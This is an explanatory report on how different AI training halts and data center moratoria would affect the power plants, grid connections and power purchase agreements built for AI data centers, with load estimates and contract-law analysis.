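# What a halt to AI training would do to the power plants and grid built for data centers

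## How AI data centers get their power and why a halt matters

An AI data center is a campus of buildings full of specialized chips. Companies use the chips to train AI models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Both take a great deal of electricity. To get it, companies have signed long contracts with power plants, paid to restart closed nuclear reactors, ordered gas turbines and reserved capacity on the grid. Utilities have planned plants and lines based on those commitments. Most of this infrastructure takes years to build and lasts for decades.

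A training halt is a legal or agreed stop to training more capable AI models. Depending on its terms, it might also stop inference or data center construction, or leave both alone. Either way, it would remove some of the demand that the power sector is already building to meet. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from the United States. North America accounts for 80% of the power in developers' 2025 proposals, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), but utility rules differ between countries, so conclusions about American utilities may not apply elsewhere.

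The demand is also new. American electricity use grew by well under 1% a year for more than two decades. Planners' forecasts in Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) imply growth of 5.7% a year over the following five years, which would mean adding plants and lines at more than six times the recent rate.

### Power, energy and the companies involved

Power is the rate at which a plant supplies electricity or a data center uses it, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 1,000 MWh every hour and 8.76 million MWh in a year. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant, and the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average.

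Load is the power a customer or region demands at a given moment. Engineers size plants and wires for the highest load, while fuel costs depend on how much energy the plants generate over time. When a customer stops drawing power, the fuel bill falls, but somebody still has to pay for the plant and the wires.

If a halt cuts data centers' demand for power, who bears the loss depends on who built the plants and wires. A utility owns the local wires and, in many states, power plants. It usually has a monopoly, so state regulators set its prices. The households and businesses that pay those prices are called ratepayers. Regulators let the utility earn a return on the investment they judge prudent, called its rate base, so it profits from building. Independent power producers own plants but have no captive customers. They sell by contract or in wholesale markets, and their investors take the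 loss if a buyer disappears. Grid operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest or ERCOT in most of Texas, own neither plants nor wires. They balance supply and demand from minute to minute and run the wholesale markets.

### From first request to full power

A developer who wants 1 GW for a new campus asks the local utility for service. The utility runs a load study, in which engineers model whether existing lines and plants could handle another gigawatt at the worst hour of the year and what the utility would have to add. The study can take a few months or well over a year. If the developer goes ahead, the two sign an interconnection agreement that sets the capacity, the service date and the developer's share of the upgrade costs, often alongside a tariff with minimum bills and exit fees. The utility then builds a substation, orders transformers to lower the voltage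 and, in many cases, builds new transmission lines. An industry source told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that a site with good land and fiber still stalls if the utility cannot commit to a date.

A data center with a grid connection still needs a power plant to supply its electricity. The developer can sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. Alternatively, the utility can build a plant and add it to the rate base, or the developer can build one next to the data center, with or without a grid link. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes how grid delays have pushed many developers toward on-site gas. However, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie warned in EUCI's *U.S. utilities caught flat-footed by surging data center electricity* that a lone plant struggles to follow a load that changes by the minute.

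The lead times for these pieces differ widely. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated them for chips, data centers and power plants. In 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, gave Quartz figures for turbines and grid work. The transformer lead times and working lives below are common industry figures.

| Component | Time to obtain or build | Working life |
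|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About half a year (Epoch AI) | About 5–6 years |
| Gigawatt-scale data center | 1–3 years (Epoch AI) | Decades, with refits |
| Large transformers | About 2–3 years | 30–40 years |
| Grid expansion | 4–7 years in normal times (Quartz) | 40 years or more |
| Gas plant | About 4 years for delivery of a turbine ordered in 2025 (Quartz) | 30 years or more |

Individual projects differ widely from these figures. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while Epoch AI put the lead time of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at four to five years. Counting from land purchase rather than the start of construction, delivery can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimated that a very large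 power plant would take two to three years, assuming that AI money would clear old bottlenecks. The queue for turbines makes that estimate look optimistic.

The parts that take longest to get generally last longest too. A two-year halt would use up more than a third of a chip's working life but less than a tenth of a gas plant's. It would be shorter than the wait for a turbine, so an owner with one on order would have to decide whether to keep paying before knowing when the halt would end.

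Companies commit to power early because waiting for it costs them more than the power does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates the capital cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. That hardware earns nothing until it has power. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins for the Carnegie Endowment, found that the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns far more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A developer who reasons this way will reserve more capacity than it is sure to need.

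### What is running, what is under construction and what is only announced

The largest operating site in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), are estimates of capacity for computing hardware alone, and actual draw can be lower. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40%, which would bring each of the three sites to roughly 1 GW or more. Several sites are still growing, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Across the main US markets, 10.9 GW of data center capacity was operating in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of it was vacant, according to the property firm CBRE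 (Vincent, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how much data center capacity is under construction. Sightline Climate, a research firm since renamed Currence, counted 140 projects worldwide due to open in 2026, totaling 16 GW. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), about 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The firm expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be delayed, and in July it still put the amount under construction at about 5 GW, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

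Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that count. Using satellite images, they find that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under way, excluding outside developers. Their forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis has a stake in the dispute because it sells a competing database, but it makes a specific objection, that Sightline's list leans toward heavily publicized megaprojects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Both firms find most of the trouble among projects where construction hasn't started.

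That is also where most of the capacity is. Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW in the US pipeline at the end of 2025, up 159% in a year, although new additions halved in the last quarter, to 25 GW. One of its analysts said that only a third of the projects were under active development and that many of the rest would never get built (Munis 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*).

Part of the excess is double counting. Developers ask several utilities to power the same project because duplicate requests cost little and carry little risk, according to London Economics (2025). In early 2025, Kelly-Detwiler noted that PPL, a utility group in Pennsylvania and Kentucky, had requests for 54 GW against a peak demand of 7 GW. By April 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the Texas record peak of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311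 GW of data center demand there as phantom. Small fees shrink the queue quickly. Utility Dive reported that American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 per study in July 2025 and said its forecast of large loads then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

Other proposals have been formally filed but show little sign of development. Uptime Institute lists Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus near Laredo, Texas, among the seven largest in its survey. Knuhtsen and colleagues saw no physical progress in satellite images of the site, and the developer's website had little besides a contact button.

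Sound projects also run late. Oracle told investors to expect delivery at its New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029 after the gas pipeline meant to supply the site lost its fast route to federal approval. Epoch AI's November list still gives 2028 as the campus's completion date.

Estimates of how much will survive run from a quarter to somewhat over half:

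- Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposals above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, which gives 25%. The arithmetic gives no credit to campuses that open smaller than planned, so it probably leans low.
- The founders of Currence, Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, say roughly half of announced US capacity will never get built.
- Goldman Sachs expects 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

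McKinsey's *Powering AI* is more optimistic and treats demand through 2030 as relatively certain. Yet its 2030 figure of 121 GW of computing load is only half of Wood Mackenzie's pipeline and includes data centers that are already running.

Few failed projects show up as cancellations. Of the projects that developers proposed between 2021 and 2024, Uptime Institute counts 3% as canceled and 48% as uncertain, delayed or stalled. A Sightline analyst said that a long delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Political risk had also risen without any halt. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity was at new risk after the November 2026 midterm elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). A halt that removed 150 GW from the American pipeline might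 therefore cancel very little that anyone was going to build. It would mainly affect projects with signed agreements, equipment on order or construction under way.

Plans for power plants have the same weakness. By mid-2026, developers had proposed or begun 378 GW of US gas plants, half of it to power data centers on site. *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the analyst who compiled the count could hardly guess which proposals were serious.

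### Whether power would pile up during a halt

Overhang means resources that pile up while AI development is stopped and could make progress jump when it resumes. The usual overhang argument is about chips. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban, developers could immediately train with far more computing than before, because chip makers would have kept improving their products. Capabilities would then climb very fast until they were back on their old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models. In one, AI companies catch up with an underlying curve as soon as a pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause delays everything by its own length. The essay concludes that the truth is somewhere between the two. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for precedents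 and found none. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* notes that some people who cite overhang mean that a pause would do net harm, while others mean only that it would help less than a naive estimate suggests.

Electricity could add to an overhang, as chips could, but there are opposing views on whether it would. One view is that it would, because plants and lines last longer than any likely halt, as the table shows. Whatever builders finished would be waiting when training resumed, and scarce power would no longer hold developers back. This view gets some support from BloombergNEF's warning that on-site gas plants, many of them meant as a stopgap until a grid connection arrives, may keep running well into the future because they are profitable to run.

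On the other view, owners would not maintain power plants for customers who might return. Without AI revenue, they would drop the unfinished projects, and other users would take over the finished ones. Advait Arun of the nonprofit Center for Public Enterprise told Utility Dive that in a market correction data centers could abandon their agreements and utilities would cut the gas plants meant for them. He expected solar and storage to go ahead because they are cheaper and other demand is growing. But he also thought that hundreds of megawatts of grid connections could sit unused, with no other customers to use them. Arun was describing a crash, in which customers run out of money. A halt might leave the same companies solvent and still earning from inference, so they could keep paying.

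How far along a project is largely determines which claim holds for it. Sunk cost is money already spent that the owner cannot recover. Cost to complete is the money still needed to finish. A rational owner ignores the sunk cost and finishes if the completed plant would be worth more than the cost to complete.

Suppose a gas plant costs $2.5 billion to build, and a halt cuts the value of its future sales, after running costs, to $1.4 billion. If the owner has spent $0.3 billion when the halt begins, finishing would take another $2.2 billion to get $1.4 billion back, and the owner should cancel. If the owner has spent $1.5 billion, finishing costs $1.0 billion and still brings in $1.4 billion. The owner should finish, and will lose $1.1 billion on the project as a whole. The switch comes once spending passes $1.1 billion, or 44% of the total. Resale moves it: an owner who could sell the turbine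 and other equipment for $0.3 billion should cancel at any point up to $1.4 billion. (The numbers are invented. For a utility, the regulator's decision on who bears the loss can change the answer.)

The owner of a power contract, plant or grid connection affected by a halt can cancel it, sell the power or capacity to other users, or keep it in reserve. Keeping it in reserve means either paying to hold it idle or mothballing it, which is shutting a plant down while preserving it so that it can run again. Only capacity in reserve is sure to be available to AI developers when the halt ends. They may be able to get back power sold to others, but the price and delay would depend on the new buyers' contracts.

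## How much electricity demand different halts would remove

How much power a halt would free depends on what it forbids. If it banned only the training of new models, the computers that serve users would keep running. A construction ban would not shut down any computers that are running, but it would stop work on data center campuses that utilities are already preparing to supply. Lawmakers and researchers have drafted both kinds of ban, along with a broader bill that could apply to models already in use.

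| Kind of halt | Load already running | Half-built sites | Future orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cap on training | Training stops, inference continues | Can open only as monitored sites | Fall unless inference alone justifies them |
| Moratorium on building | No change at first | Work stops | Stop until Congress passes new laws |
| Superintelligence ban, narrow reading | The largest training runs stop | Can continue | Depend on how long the pause lasts |
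| Superintelligence ban, literal reading | Many current models stop too | Can continue, with little to run | Fall steeply |
| Pause by one company | Rivals can take it over | Rivals can take them over | Move to rivals |
| Pause by one country | Training stops there | Depends on the terms | Some move abroad |

### A cap on training that leaves existing models running

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring,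 and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. People could keep using existing models.

By a rough calculation, a 1 GW campus could finish the largest legal run, 10²⁴ operations, in about an hour. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 700,000 chip-hours. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kW including cooling, so the campus would hold about 700,000 of them. The cap applies to each run, so in principle a company could keep the campus busy with thousands of small ones. But the coalition would have to approve every run above 10²² operations, and the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which would remove most of the reason for small runs. In practice, nearly all the electricity demand from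 training would disappear.

The draft doesn't forbid finishing a data center, but it requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, to be in a monitored facility. It also calls for few enough of these facilities that inspectors can cover them. The owner of a half-built campus would need the coalition's acceptance of the site and enough inference work to fill it. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and sales of advanced chips would need the coalition's approval.

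The length of the halt would do the most to reduce future orders. Scher and colleagues expect that it might last for decades, as long as a gas plant runs, and nobody would order a turbine now to supply training runs in the 2050s. There would probably also be warning before the treaty. MIRI sketches a path that begins with joint statements and chip tracking and only later reaches binding limits, so developers might cut their orders well before any limit took effect.

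### A stop to building

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop data center construction but not AI training. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and it has not become law. It covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 MW, whatever its use, with equipment that can deliver 20 kW or more to a single server rack or that cools the hardware with liquid. Conventional racks usually draw less than 20 kW, while racks of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kW, so the equipment test would cover nearly every new AI campus and some other large data centers.

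From the day the bill became law, building or upgrading such a site "may not commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means that existing permits and signed contracts would not protect half-built sites. A campus that had reserved 1 GW and was running 400 MW when the law took effect would stay at 400 MW. The utility would keep its existing load but would not gain the other 600 MW, for which it may have already ordered transformers and started a power plant. The state pauses on new grid connections also hold back future load without affecting what is already running.

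Data centers already running might shrink slowly if "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with new ones, since AI chips have short working lives. The bill doesn't define the word. The office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), describes the companion bill as a ban on new data centers and the expansion of existing ones, which suggests that the sponsors were mainly thinking of upgrades that make sites bigger. A court might still read the Senate's wording more broadly.

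Power plants are mostly outside the ban. Its definition covers equipment and structures that are on a data center's site and have the same owner, so it might stop a developer from building its own gas plant next to the servers. It would not cover a utility's substation or a power station elsewhere. A utility could therefore lawfully finish a plant for a campus whose buildings the ban had stopped.

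The moratorium has no end date, so a utility planner would not know when to expect the missing 600 MW. Congress would first have to pass laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with the public, keep new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills and let affected communities reject them. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The U.S. Senate bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, so a developer could not ship its chips to a campus in one of those countries.

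### A ban on superintelligence and its "precursors"

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of "advanced" AI. The bill counts AI as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

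On its own, that pause would remove less load than MIRI's treaty because it sets a ceiling on training compute that is ten times higher. A run just below that ceiling could occupy a 1 GW campus of H100s for ten hours without anyone's approval. A company could keep a lot of hardware busy with such runs, training smaller or more specialized models.

Another part of the bill could remove much more electricity demand. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed "precursor" traits. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research. Read literally, the clause would make it a crime to keep the leading models running, so inference would stop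 along with training.

Casar described a milder bill, saying it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the plan in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some models might return to service after retraining. But individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so a cautious company might switch off any model whose status was in doubt.

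The sponsors' summary contains no limit on building data centers, so work on half-built sites could continue. Whether anyone would pay for that work depends on how long the department took to write its rules. Nobody can estimate that with confidence because the department doesn't exist.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Such a law would forbid some work whose power draw looks like that of inference, such as AI agents writing code and running experiments for the company that made them. The same chips could still serve ordinary customers' requests.

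### A pause by one company or one country

If a single AI company stopped training, its rivals would want its chips. xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data center and was handing it to Anthropic, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the industry in the second quarter of 2026. Such a handover changes the data center's user but leaves the load with the same utility. A company that paused training could also transfer its half-built sites and reserved power, if its contracts allowed.

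A pause in one country would remove more demand. Chinese companies could not quickly take over American training because, as Second Thoughts describes, export controls have left China short of advanced chips and of data centers to run them in. Over several years, developers could build data centers in other countries if they could get chips there.

A one-country pause might also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If Washington lifted the pause then, training would have stopped for less time than a utility waits for a large transformer. Most owners of power projects would keep building through a halt they expected to be that short. However, a government might well keep the pause in place after losing its lead.

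### How much of the computing is training

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between training and other uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion for research and training and $2 billion for serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments rather than the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Google engineers, by contrast, reported in 2022 that inference had taken about three-fifths of the energy the company used for machine learning over the previous three years, and training about two-fifths.

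Both figures predate the boom in AI agents, which can work for minutes or hours on one request. According to Second Thoughts, a software engineer who runs many agents at once can easily use more computing in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. That has probably raised the share of computing that goes to users. Research has grown too, and agents now do part of it. In November 2026, Reason reported, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mainly because the company used AI in its research. The two older estimates are consistent with research and training using 40% to 70% of a leading developer's computing, but the true share could now be outside that range. The share is likely to be lower at a data center that mainly rents computing to other businesses.

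How much of that share stops would depend on how the halt is worded. A law that banned only the final training run of each new model might at first stop a tenth or less of a developer's computing. But experiments are largely preparation for those runs, so a company that could never do them would gradually give up many of its experiments too.

### The remaining-load formula

Four quantities give a rough estimate of a site's load after a halt: its load before the halt (L), the share of that load that powers the halted work (t), the share of the freed capacity that inference refills (r), and the fraction of its normal power that the remaining idle capacity draws (i). Servers left on but idle still use power to run their memory, fans and network links.

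remaining load = L × [(1 − t) + t·r + t·(1 − r)·i]

Inside the brackets, 1 − t is the work the halt doesn't affect, t·r is the refilled part, and t·(1 − r)·i is the power the idle machines draw.

Take a 1 GW campus with t = 0.4, r = 0.5 and i = 0.2. Untouched work uses 600 MW. Of the 400 MW freed, inference takes up 200 MW. The idle machines once drew the other 200 MW and now draw 40 MW. The campus still needs 840 MW, so the halt has removed 160 MW, or about 1.4 million MWh over a year. These values are illustrative, and changing them moves the answer a long way:

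| Illustrative case | t | r | i | Load left from 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 840 MW |
| Only final training runs stop | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 960 MW |
| First days, before any refilling | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 680 MW |
| Inference takes everything freed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1,000 MW |
| Research-heavy developer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 720 MW |
| Same developer, no refilling, idle servers off | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 300 MW |
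| All work on the site stops, servers idle | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 200 MW |

The last row could describe a campus used only for training or, if the superintelligence ban is read literally, any campus that runs leading models.

The lost load simplifies to L·t·(1 − r)·(1 − i). Because the factors multiply, the loss is small whenever the halted share is small or inference refills most of the gap. At a 1 GW campus with i = 0.2, inference would have to refill about 69% of the freed capacity to keep the loss below 100 MW if t is 0.4, and about 82% if t is 0.7. The owner has some control over i, since it can switch servers off to save energy or leave them on for quick use.

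The formula uses the same power draw per chip for inference as for training. Chips often draw less for inference, so the actual remaining load would be somewhat lower. The formula also covers only sites that were already running and leaves out campuses that never open.

### Whether inference would fill the gap

The case for a high r is that AI companies did not have enough computing for their users in mid-2026. Second Thoughts reported that demand was growing faster than supply and that providers were tightening usage limits or replacing flat fees with charges based on use. Rents for H100 chips, a four-year-old design, had begun to rise sharply after years of decline, because customers were willing to use any available chip, old or new. A company forced to stop training could sell the freed hours almost at once. It would gain in the short run, because it would earn revenue from inference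 instead of spending money on training.

How quickly this would happen depends on how fast inference grows. In the base case, inference starts at 600 MW and would have to grow by two-thirds to use all 400 MW of freed power. Installed AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to the same essay. If inference grew at that pace after the halt, it would use all the freed power in about five months. If it grew by 30% a year, it would take about two years, and r would reach 0.5 after a little more than a year. For the research-heavy developer, which starts with 300 MW of inference, using all the freed power would take about a year at the faster pace and four and a half years at the slower one.

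The weak point is that better models have driven much of the growth. Agents caused the shortage, and they became useful because newer models could work for longer without help. The Second Thoughts essayist paid $400 a month for AI subscriptions and expected the same capabilities to cost a tenth as much within a year, but he expected to spend more because he would want the newest models. With no newer models during a training halt, some customers would spend less. But lower prices would also bring in people who can't afford agents today, and businesses would keep finding uses for the models they had. The net effect is a matter of judgment, because no one has seen the AI market without new models.

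MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research into more efficient chips and into methods that sharply reduce the computing needed for training. Slower efficiency gains would push electricity demand in both directions. Prices would fall less and attract fewer new users, but each request would keep using about as much electricity as before.

Even if inference filled the running sites, companies might stop ordering new ones. A developer who reserves power in 2026 for a campus that opens in 2029 has to forecast what people will pay for in 2029, and the forecast usually assumes much better models. Suppose a company has the 1 GW campus from the base case and has ordered another 2 GW to open in three years. To use all 3 GW for inference alone, it would have to increase its inference load from 600 MW to 3,000 MW, which takes growth of 71% a year. At 30% a year, the load would reach about 1,320 MW,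 enough to fill the existing campus and use only 320 MW of the new 2 GW. In this invented example, the halt removes at most 320 MW of running load and makes almost 1,700 MW of orders unnecessary.

So the refilling argument is convincing for computers that are already running, at least after the first year, but much weaker for campuses that exist only as contracts. Half-built sites fall in between. Their owners would compare the cost of finishing them with what inference alone could earn, and might still have to pay for the chips.

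The two can also affect each other. Second Thoughts describes a feedback loop in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's success attracts investment, customers and talent, which bring more success. If a halt made investors doubt the companies' future, a developer that relied on their money might fail to pay for power it had reserved, even with every running chip in use. Another company would probably take over the chips, because demand for them would remain, but it would have less reason to take over the reservations.

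Chips that switch to inference could switch back to training as soon as the halt ended, so a high r would do little by itself to reduce the overhang.

### How monitoring would move load from place to place

A halt could leave national electricity demand almost unchanged and still be expensive for particular utilities, because a utility can't move its substation when a customer relocates. MIRI's treaty would deliberately cause such moves by having governments gather AI chips into a small number of accessible facilities, where inspectors could check that nobody is training a forbidden model. A cluster just over the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is roughly as large as a well-funded university laboratory's and draws only about 22 kW, so the rule would apply to practically every data center with AI chips.

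Suppose ten data centers, each served by a different utility, use 50 MW apiece for AI chips, and all the chips move to one large campus. The chips still use 500 MW nationally, but each of the ten utilities loses 50 MW of demand, and the utility serving the campus has to supply 500 MW more. The ten data centers could keep running their ordinary servers, which the treaty doesn't cover.

The receiving campus would probably be one of the largest that already exist. Inspectors could check more chips in one visit at a site with hundreds of thousands of them, and those chips would not have to move. But the campus would need room for the incoming chips, and halting its training runs would free chips and some power, not rack space. The most useful destination would be a half-built campus with a working grid connection, finished buildings and no chips yet. Consolidation might therefore save some half-built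 projects that would otherwise have been cancelled when training ended, while emptying smaller sites that were running well.

Trucks can move chips in weeks, but a utility may need years to bring in more power. If the receiving site lacked capacity, the chips would wait in storage, and demand would fall at the old sites long before it rose at the new one. Some of the load might also move to other countries. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join a halt, so a small country's AI work could run in a monitored facility abroad and use the host country's electricity.

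Some sites would fail inspection. The treaty would require a facility to close if inspectors could not confirm what its chips were doing, even if the chips were only serving users. MIRI notes that inspectors could instead limit the speed of the links between chips, because large training runs need fast links. Such a site could then keep answering users' requests, and its utility would keep most of the load.

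## Power purchase agreements and reactor restarts

Under most power purchase agreements, a company would have to keep paying for electricity it no longer needed during a training halt, even if a government had ordered the halt. These contracts can run for 20 years and exist largely to give the plant's owner and lenders a steady income. The company could usually recover much of the money by reselling the power.

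### How a PPA works

In a physical PPA, the seller delivers electricity at an agreed point, usually on the grid, and the buyer takes it there and pays for each MWh. In a financial PPA, the plant sells its power to the wholesale market, the buyer gets its electricity from its own utility, and the two settle the difference between a fixed price and the market price. If the fixed price is $70 per MWh and the market price is $50, the buyer pays the seller $20 for each MWh the plant generates. If the market price is $80, the seller pays the buyer $10. A training halt would not interfere with a financial PPA, because the buyer does not have to use the plant's power.

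Many PPAs are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for an agreed amount of power whether or not it uses it. When the contract covers one plant's output, that amount is often whatever the plant generates, so the buyer owes nothing if the plant never runs. Payments also don't start until the seller has met certain conditions, such as getting licenses and a grid connection. Some contracts let the buyer leave if the seller misses a final deadline. The seller therefore carries most of the risk of building the plant until deliveries begin.

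The tech companies' nuclear contracts are private, but Edison Electric Institute and National Energy Marketers Association's *Master Power Purchase & Sale Agreement* (2000) shows how the industry commonly treats a buyer that stops taking power. Utilities and traders fill in this model contract, known as the EEI agreement, for their own deals. Companies still use it. In September 2026, for example, staff at MCE (2026), a public electricity supplier in California, asked for approval to sign one with a J.P. Morgan company.

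Under the EEI agreement, a buyer that doesn't take the power owes the contract price minus the price at which the seller can resell it. The seller does not have to run its plants differently to reduce that amount. Failing to take power is not a default, so a buyer that pays the difference every month can keep the contract going for years. If the buyer doesn't pay within three business days of a written notice, it is in default, and the seller can pick a date within the next 20 days to end all the deals between them. The seller can then demand a termination payment equal to the present value of its losses from ending the deals. In effect, the buyer pays all the future monthly differences as one lump sum, due within two business days of the bill.

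Sellers also want protection against buyers that can't pay. The EEI agreement lets the parties name a guarantor, often the buyer's parent company, and set the amount it guarantees. They can also set a credit rating below which the seller can ask for collateral. If a halt damaged a smaller AI company's prospects, rating agencies might downgrade it, and the seller could then demand collateral. Failing to provide the collateral would be a default, which could make the whole termination payment due within weeks. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would be much less likely to face this because they have large businesses outside AI.

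A buyer can also assign its contract to another company, normally with the seller's consent and only if the new buyer's credit is good enough. If only one AI company paused, a rival might take over its PPA at the contract price. If all AI companies had to stop, the new buyer would probably come from another industry and pay only the market price, so the original buyer would have to cover the difference.

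### Whether a halt would excuse the buyer

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. Under the EEI agreement, the event must also have been "not anticipated" when the parties made the deal. The clause specifically excludes a buyer's loss of its markets and its "inability economically to use or resell" the power, the two claims an AI company would be most likely to make. The law firm Katten's *Derivatives Advisory* quotes the same exclusions from a competing model contract, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association's power annex.

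A company that paused voluntarily, whether alone or by agreement with others, could not use the clause, because the pause was within its control. A law against training would be outside a buyer's control, but it would not stop the buyer from taking electricity at a point on the grid and paying for it. Even a moratorium on building data centers would not stop this, because a company with a half-built campus could still take the power it had ordered for the site and sell it to someone else.

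The buyer's case could be even weaker if the company signed the PPA after the moratorium and superintelligence bills reached Congress, because the seller could argue that the buyer had anticipated a halt. This argument might fail, because most bills never become law and companies don't plan around all of them. But it gives buyers good reason to ask for explicit terms about a halt in any new contract.

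Some contracts have terms more favorable to buyers. Law Insider, a contract database, has a clause from three PPAs under which force majeure includes government action such as "a moratorium on any activities related to this Agreement." An AI company could argue that running its data center was a related activity, and the seller would reply that the agreement was about electricity. The clause also excuses a party if a legislature fails to approve its budget, so it probably comes from contracts with public agencies. There is no sign that the companies selling nuclear power to tech companies have accepted a similar clause.

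Even a successful force majeure claim usually suspends a contract rather than ending it. But many contracts allow termination if the event lasts long enough, often a year or two, and a halt as long as the one MIRI has in mind would easily qualify.

A change-in-law clause sets out who pays when a new law makes a deal illegal or more expensive to carry out. In PPAs it mostly protects the seller, for example against a new tax on the plant. A training halt would not make it illegal to generate or buy electricity, so a buyer would need a clause that covered laws about its data centers. The same issue arose in Texas in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects before any more could connect to the grid. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) told clients that whether such a moratorium counted as force majeure or a change in law would depend on the wording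 of each agreement.

If the contract does not release the buyer, the buyer can turn to general contract law. Impossibility, and its more lenient modern form, impracticability, excuse a party that cannot reasonably perform. They would rarely help an AI company, which could still pay. The law firm Quarles' guide *Supply Chain Survival Series* notes that price increases alone do not make a contract impossible to perform. Frustration of purpose fits better because it covers a party that can perform but would no longer get what it made the deal for. In the leading English case, *Krell v. Henry*, a man had rented rooms to watch the coronation of Edward VII. The coronation was postponed when the king fell ill, and the court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent.

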